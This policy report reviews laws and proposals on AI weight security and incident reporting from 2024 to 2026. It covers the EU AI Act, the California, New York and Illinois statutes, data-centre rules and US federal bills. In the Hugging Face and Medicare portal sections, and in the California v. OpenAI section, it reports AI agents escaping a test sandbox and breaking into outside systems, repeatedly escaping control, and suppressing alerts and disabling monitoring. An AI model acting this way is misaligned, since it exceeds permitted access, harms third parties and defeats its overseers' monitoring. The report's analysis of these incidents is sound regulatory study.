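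The House passed its own defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-November the Senate's version contained all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House had offered comments and some wording but no endorsement. Support grew after Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia that month. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the provisions.

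Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators. He approved all three bills on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, which had changed little.

Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill by 5 December, and neither chamber had voted on it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. A year earlier, however, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip export measure from the defence bill. The final wording will also determine whether companies must report chips they cannot account for, or whether Commerce can leave that duty out of its rules.

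## The first laws requiring AI developers to secure weights and report incidents, 2024 to 2027

No US federal law governs how AI developers protect their model weights. BIS repealed its only rule on the subject in November 2026, and the Chip Security Act covers hardware. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states adopted laws that require the largest developers to have security measures for weights and to report certain incidents. The European rules include a list of measures, while the state laws let each company write its own plan. The state laws mostly don't require companies to report stolen weights until someone has died or been hurt.

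### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 55 covers companies that offer a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" in the EU, regardless of their revenue or where they are based. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed US export category for weights.

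Article 55 requires these companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the act's preamble, the reports go to the Commission and to national authorities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's published text of the recital lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and cyberattacks among the dangers to consider. Neither the article nor the preamble defines "adequate" or sets a reporting deadline in days.

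The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can also show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

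Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside criminals and any other attackers the company expects. The code describes the outside criminals as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start with no access to the company. This is close to the attacker in RAND's SL3. Signatories must explain to the Commission how far their measures match guidance such as RAND's. Each company decides for itself whether to expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

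An appendix lists 25 security objectives and at least one measure for achieving each. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They run background checks on staff who could read or alter the weights, and review access to them at least every six months. They also isolate models in sandboxes (closed test environments) so that a model cannot copy out its own weights.

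A signatory can replace a listed measure if it explains how the alternative achieves the same objective, much as shops can under the payment card standard. The code is looser than that standard on outside checks, calling for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, which the company initially decides for itself.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, mainly checks documents. By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must give the office a report describing its security goal and all its security measures. It can redact only what national security law requires, and it normally has to update the report on its most capable model at least every six months. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

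Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Its powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by a website that explains the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, a short time for an investigation to end in a fine, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret "adequate".

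### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

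A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not list specific security measures. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

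A developer whose framework promises background checks for everyone who can copy the weights would violate California law by skipping them, but a rival that never promised the checks could skip them legally. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although rivals, customers and journalists can compare what they publish. TSA's pipeline rules also let each company write its own plan, but TSA must approve the plan before it becomes binding, whereas nobody approves the frameworks in California.

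The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The act gives the office no power to inspect a company's security. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or follow its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

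Employees may be the state's best source of information. The act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law. For example, a company could not legally retaliate against an engineer on such a team for reporting that it had quietly dropped a promised safeguard.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds:

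- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

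The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The first version was stricter about stolen weights than California's law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer would have had to report the theft or accidental release of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

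Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced almost the whole text with one modelled on California's law. The amended act covers the same large developers as California's, requires the same kind of framework and uses the same four kinds of incident. The theft of weights now counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

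Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

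New York is stricter than California in other ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. They must register with the office, name their main owners and a contact person, and renew every two years. Developers that fail to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

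The office can also write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could, without a new law, ask developers to submit their frameworks. It might also ask for more information about stolen weights, although a developer would probably object that lawmakers had deliberately removed that duty. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Illinois and the outside auditor

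Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act takes its thresholds and four kinds of incident from California's law, and its 72-hour reporting deadline from New York's. Developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

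Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

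An audit could catch a company that promised background checks and never carried them out. The Pentagon's experience with contractors that certified their own compliance suggests that catching such failures matters. But under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and does not have to judge whether that framework would stop a capable thief. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits.

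The version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill before final passage set the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to hire an auditor was one of the violations.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. This is probably true of paperwork, but for securing weights, the common standard only requires a company to publish a plan and follow it.

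### When someone copies the weights and nobody is hurt

Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen account to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The developer's security team confirms the theft at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, and as far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the copy.

| Law | Usual deadline | Urgent deadline | Recipient | Report of this theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, within 5 days |
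| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if urgent | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority if urgent | No |
| Illinois act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, and an appropriate authority if urgent | No |

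Only the European code clearly requires a report. It treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an intruder or the model itself copies them. A signatory would have until Sunday to report, since the code presumably means calendar days here and uses "business days" elsewhere. The signatory would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

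A developer that had not signed the code could argue that it had nothing to report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the code adds cybersecurity breaches to that list. The Commission might reply that losing model weights worth billions is serious harm to property, but no court has ruled on this.

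In the three states, the theft would not be a critical safety incident because nobody has died or been injured. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that learned the thief was planning an attack would still have no duty to report under these laws.

If the model had copied its own weights by deceiving its developer, the developer might have had to report it. That could be an incident of the fourth kind, which covers deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

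Waiting for an injury also makes a report less likely. A developer can see how customers use the model on its own servers, but it has no records of how a stolen copy is used. If someone used the copy in an attack six months later, investigators would have to find out which model the attacker had used and tell the developer. By then it would be too late for the government to warn likely victims or look for the thief while the evidence was fresh.

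The narrower definition does keep reports few and serious, and a state emergency office can do little about a foreign spy agency. The federal government is better placed to respond, and CIRCIA will probably require a report of this theft once its rule takes effect. But CIRCIA's coverage has gaps, so New York's original wording would have provided a useful backup.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

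In the best-known incidents since these laws began to apply, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests by their developer. These incidents did not involve stolen weights.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models being tested included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

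SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a large frontier developer. But no deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was an incident of the fourth kind. That depends on disputed facts. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but the law requires deception aimed at the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI might also argue that a test of hacking ability is designed to provoke this kind of behaviour. The state could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside the sandbox, not escape from it.

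If the break-in qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Press reports mention no such filing, but a filing would have been confidential. The office's first annual summary, due in 2027, may show whether it received any reports.

The European code fits the case better. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, that a signatory's model has led to, and gives the company five days to report them after it learns of its model's involvement. It is unclear whether this duty extends to a model that the company has not yet put on the EU market. The Commission's enforcement powers also did not begin until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

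According to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. One of the systems was a Medicare data portal. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. It also reported that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor.

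The three-month delay may not have broken any of the four laws. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would again apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The code's five-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and OpenAI may have discovered the breach only during the wider review of its agents that followed the July break-in. If so, the delay reflects poor monitoring more than late reporting.

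If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, none of the four laws requires the developer to tell that organisation. Developers report to a government office in Brussels, California, New York or Illinois. The victim's own reporting duties are of little use if it hasn't noticed the intrusion. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, but a duty to notify victims would have been the most useful requirement for Australia.

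### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. In the complaint, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

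Press accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only a fine. The state wants a judge to order secure testing environments and better monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The two older laws allow these remedies and do not depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if, for example, the court treated each misleading statement as a separate violation.

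Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of them.

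The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This conduct comes closer to the fourth kind of incident, because the agents interfered with the developer's own oversight and did so outside a test. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

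OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. Those reports count in OpenAI's favour, since the public would know much less about the break-in without them. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

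### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress or a federal court could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November, supporters of a federal override tried to add one to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing it, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress passed the defence bill without the override.

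President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. IAPP reports that the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

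Each of the three states can also let a developer meet the state's incident reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent and is intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. CIRCIA would probably not qualify, because it covers cyberattacks in general. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

Two federal bills from 2026 address incident reporting. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report activities including unauthorised access, theft and a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A bill published by Mark Warner,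 a Virginia Democrat (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of harm, so an event could qualify even if nobody had been injured.

The House bill's seven-day reporting deadline would be shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill without overriding state law, California could accept a federal report in place of a state one, but New York and Illinois might decide that seven days was too slow.

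## Proposals to regulate AI data centres and developers as critical infrastructure, 2024 to 2026

The laws in California, New York and Illinois treat frontier developers as a new kind of company that needs its own rules. Governments could instead extend infrastructure law, which already covers some data centres that house accelerators. The European Union regulates data centres under the same directive as power companies, and Britain has drafted similar rules. In the United States, grid regulators have begun to look at AI data centres because they use so much electricity. The federal government has so far asked developers only for voluntary commitments, and bills that would impose binding requirements have not become law.

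### Data centres in EU and British law

The EU's main cybersecurity law for infrastructure is NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state has to write into its own law. It covers cloud and data centre companies alongside energy, transport and banking, and broadly applies to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must control access to their systems, prepare for disruptions and check the security of their suppliers, and senior managers have to approve the measures. After a significant incident, a company has 24 hours to warn the national authorities, 72 hours to send a fuller notice and a month to send a final report. Fines for the largest companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

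A 2024 EU regulation defines the significant incidents that cloud companies must report. They include outages of more than 30 minutes and apparently malicious breaches of the confidentiality of data on the service. If an intruder copied a model's weights from rented servers in Frankfurt, the cloud company would therefore probably have 24 hours to report the theft, even if its service was never interrupted.

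The AI developer might have no such duty, because NIS2 doesn't list AI development as a sector. The directive's definition of a data centre service also leaves out facilities that a company runs only for itself. A developer that trained its models in its own building and sold no cloud services could fall outside the directive.

EU member states had until October 2024 to pass national laws implementing the NIS2 Directive. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to do so fully.

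The British government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition since 2015. The designation gave operators closer contact with the security agencies and support in an emergency, but imposed no new security duties. The government left those to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 and which had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026.

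As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, enough for about eight of Nvidia's 72-processor server racks. Unlike NIS2, it would also cover data centres that a company, such as an AI developer, uses only for its own computing, if their capacity is at least 10 megawatts. Operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

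The British bill would also require data centre operators to notify customers, including AI developers that rent servers in Britain, of break-ins and other incidents likely to harm them.

### Why American grid regulators worry about data centres

A data centre in the United States is normally a customer of the grid, and the NERC CIP standards do not apply to customers. But AI data centres can disturb the grid in a way older factories could not, because tens of thousands of accelerators controlled by one program can start or stop work together in a fraction of a second. An aluminium smelter takes seconds or minutes to change its power use, which gives grid operators time to respond.

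The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that large training runs already cause swings in power use by accident (IFP, 2026). When the chips pause together, for example to save a snapshot of the model, power use can change by tens of megawatts. Engineers sometimes prevent this by running pointless calculations during the pauses, using a software setting with "no_powerplant_blowup" in its name. At a site that draws a gigawatt, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

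An intruder who took over the software that manages a data centre's power use could cause such swings on purpose and time them to do the most damage. IFP argues that AI is making this kind of attack easier. In a test called Cooling Tower, an AI model has to break into a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling. In March 2026 the best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps. In May a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP acknowledges that success in a simulation does not prove that anyone could use the model to break into a well-defended plant.

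NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024. On 4 May 2026 it published a voluntary guideline recommending that utilities and data centres consider physical and computer security from the planning stage. The guideline also recommends separating networks, encrypting communications, restricting remote access, checking suppliers, testing defences and planning jointly for incidents. The same day, NERC sent utilities its highest level of alert because an earlier survey had found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks from computing loads. Utilities must report how they have responded, but IFP says the alert does not oblige them to carry out its measures.

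Binding rules will take longer. NERC has proposed to register a new type of company, the "computational load entity", covering sites that connect at 60 kilovolts or more, have at least 20 megawatts of total load and host at least one megawatt of computing. NERC can do this because section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators. The organisation has promised to file the registration criteria and the first standards with FERC by 31 December 2026, and IFP expects enforceable duties no earlier than 2028.

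Those first standards cover areas such as data sharing, electrical protection and communication with grid operators. In May, NERC's drafting team left computer security out of this phase and set no date for adding it. The only commenter to raise the CIP standards directly, the Texas grid operator ERCOT, had suggested leaving them for later.

### The Institute for Progress proposal: faster connection for better security

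In February 2026, FERC was considering national rules for connecting large customers to the grid, including a faster route for those that agree to cut their power use when the grid is short. IFP proposed that FERC offer this route only to data centres that secure the systems that could affect the grid. This would give owners a reason to improve security, because they badly need quick connections. Dominion, a Virginia utility, had requests from large customers that month for about 70 gigawatts, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served.

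A data centre on the faster route would have to:

- list the control systems and communication links that face the grid
- separate its office network, its AI computing and its control systems from one another
- require multifactor authentication and keep logs, with strict limits on vendors' remote access
- manage software flaws and control changes to the programs that govern power use
- promptly tell the grid operator about any attack that could affect its power use
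- protect its substations and backup power equipment
- have an outside assessor confirm all this before it is switched on and at intervals afterwards.

FERC would set these interim conditions, and the utility would write them into the connection agreement. NERC would meanwhile write permanent standards through its usual process, in which the industry votes on drafts. The proposal relies on section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC change unfair terms for interstate transmission, and section 215(d)(5), which lets it order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject.

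The proposal has several weak points. State regulators have traditionally overseen how retail customers connect to the grid and could challenge FERC's authority in court. IFP accepts that FERC might issue a policy statement, which would be quicker than a rule but not directly binding. A data centre that took the slower route would have no security duties until NERC's standards were in place, and one that generated all its own power could avoid both.

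The owner also has much less reason to keep the bargain once the data centre is connected, because a utility is unlikely to disconnect a gigawatt customer over a late software patch. NERC's fines would eventually provide a penalty, but the interim conditions would need one of their own.

The conditions' largest limitation for AI is that they protect the grid from the data centre. Separating the networks would make it somewhat harder for an intruder to reach the model weights through the cooling controls, but a data centre could meet every condition and still fail to stop an employee from stealing the weights.

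### RAND's four designs for developers

Mitch and colleagues, who compared security regimes across American industries, used the results to draw up four ways to improve security at AI developers.

The strictest design is a set of standards that the government writes and enforces. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department, and developers of high-risk models would have to register them and get a security plan approved. Inspectors would visit developers, and government hackers would test their defences. The institute could fine a company, publish its failures or suspend its operations. RAND intended this design to protect developers from hostile states.

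A second approach uses federal purchasing. The government would extend FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services, to AI developers. A developer would have to meet a low, medium or high standard depending on how agencies planned to use its models. Outside assessors would check compliance, and a developer that did not comply could lose its approval.

Under industry certification, a consortium of companies and other interested groups would set the standards. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules and submit to outside audits. They could also lose their certificates, which would be listed in a public register.

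The lightest option leaves security to each company, but government agencies could share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, test companies' defences and help vet staff.

| RAND design | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
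| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the RAND team's judgements, since none of the four regimes existed for AI developers. The team reasoned that a voluntary scheme can't require much, because companies will leave or never join. Federal purchasing has the same weakness, though it is less severe because government contracts are large. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer may risk a large contract rather than accept the government's terms.

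According to RAND, industry certification has one advantage over a government regime. Companies may take standards more seriously if they help to write them, and their engineers know which measures would work. Utilities wrote the grid's CIP standards this way, but FERC had the power to make them binding.

### The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

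A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then jointly choose some of those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. The order also calls for CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including these models where appropriate.

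Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or government approval before release. That limit does not affect powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

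The framework fits RAND's lightest design, self-regulation with government help. It gives the government an early look at what a model can do, but sets no standard for how a developer must protect the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and tests.

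Outsiders have had trouble judging the framework. On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, but that reason does not apply to the terms on which companies take part.

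### The White House accord of 29 September

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

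The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for abilities in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons, and tries to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure managers fix any problems.

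Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It will also announce how it plans to put the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for the controls will be in place. The companies will also aim for the board committees to have met by then to review compliance.

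The auditors will be hired a month before the minimum standards are due. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single test method, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Two auditors could examine similar safeguards by different methods and reach different conclusions, with no regulator to decide which was right.

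The accord falls between RAND's two lightest designs. It has the outside audits of an industry certification scheme, but no public register and no certificate that a company could lose. Press accounts describe controls on how models behave but do not mention a required level of protection for weights. A company could monitor its models well and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights.

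The commitments could matter even though they are voluntary, because investors and journalists can ask for the results of an audit that a company has publicly promised. A state could also cite a broken promise in court, since California's case against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's statements about safety.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. federal bill on developers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July with four other members. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and, like the state laws, apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

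The duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report incidents and publish information about new models |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
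| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

A large developer's framework would have to cover the security of unpublished weights, as in California. Unlike in California, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework within 180 days, so a company could no longer comply by making weak commitments and keeping them. The Under Secretary might, for example, require controls similar to those in RAND's standard for SL3.

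The annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. For the very large companies, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. The government could revoke the organisation's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organisation a reason to resist pressure from the company that pays it. Illinois's law provides for the compliance audit but not for an independent judgement of whether the framework is good enough.

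Assessors would check whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. There is no agreed way to estimate either the benefits or the risk, so much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules and the assessors' judgement.

The bill is much clearer about stolen weights. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any copying or alteration of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. A company would have 72 hours after confirming that its weights had been copied to tell the Commerce Department. The state laws would not require a report of copying alone. The bill's requirement would also apply to a small laboratory with no revenue, which CIRCIA's size test might miss.

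Loss of control of a model would also count as an incident, even without any injury. The bill does not define the term in detail, and a broad reading could cover the more than 80 cases that OpenAI disclosed to California's attorney general.

A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million for each day it continued, so a report ten days late could cost about $10 million. California's law, by contrast, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could sue if the federal government had not already done so. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

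The FRONTIER Act is close to RAND's government-enforced design, with minimum standards, incident reports, fines and a power to stop work. The main difference is that RAND proposed government inspections and penetration tests, while the bill relies heavily on private assessors. The United States has few organisations that could assess a very large developer's defences against a foreign state, and the duty to hire an assessor would begin only a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take a client.

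### The American AI Security Act and other bills

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would in effect make the NSA review in the June order compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or a substantially changed version. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

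The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. An is-informed letter, by contrast, blocks a model until the government acts.

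Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace the government. His argument is strong for tests involving weapons, where the most useful information is secret. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

The bill has the legal force of RAND's strictest design but a narrower purpose. It addresses what users could do with a released model and does not cover theft before release. Weights exist for weeks or months before release, and the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

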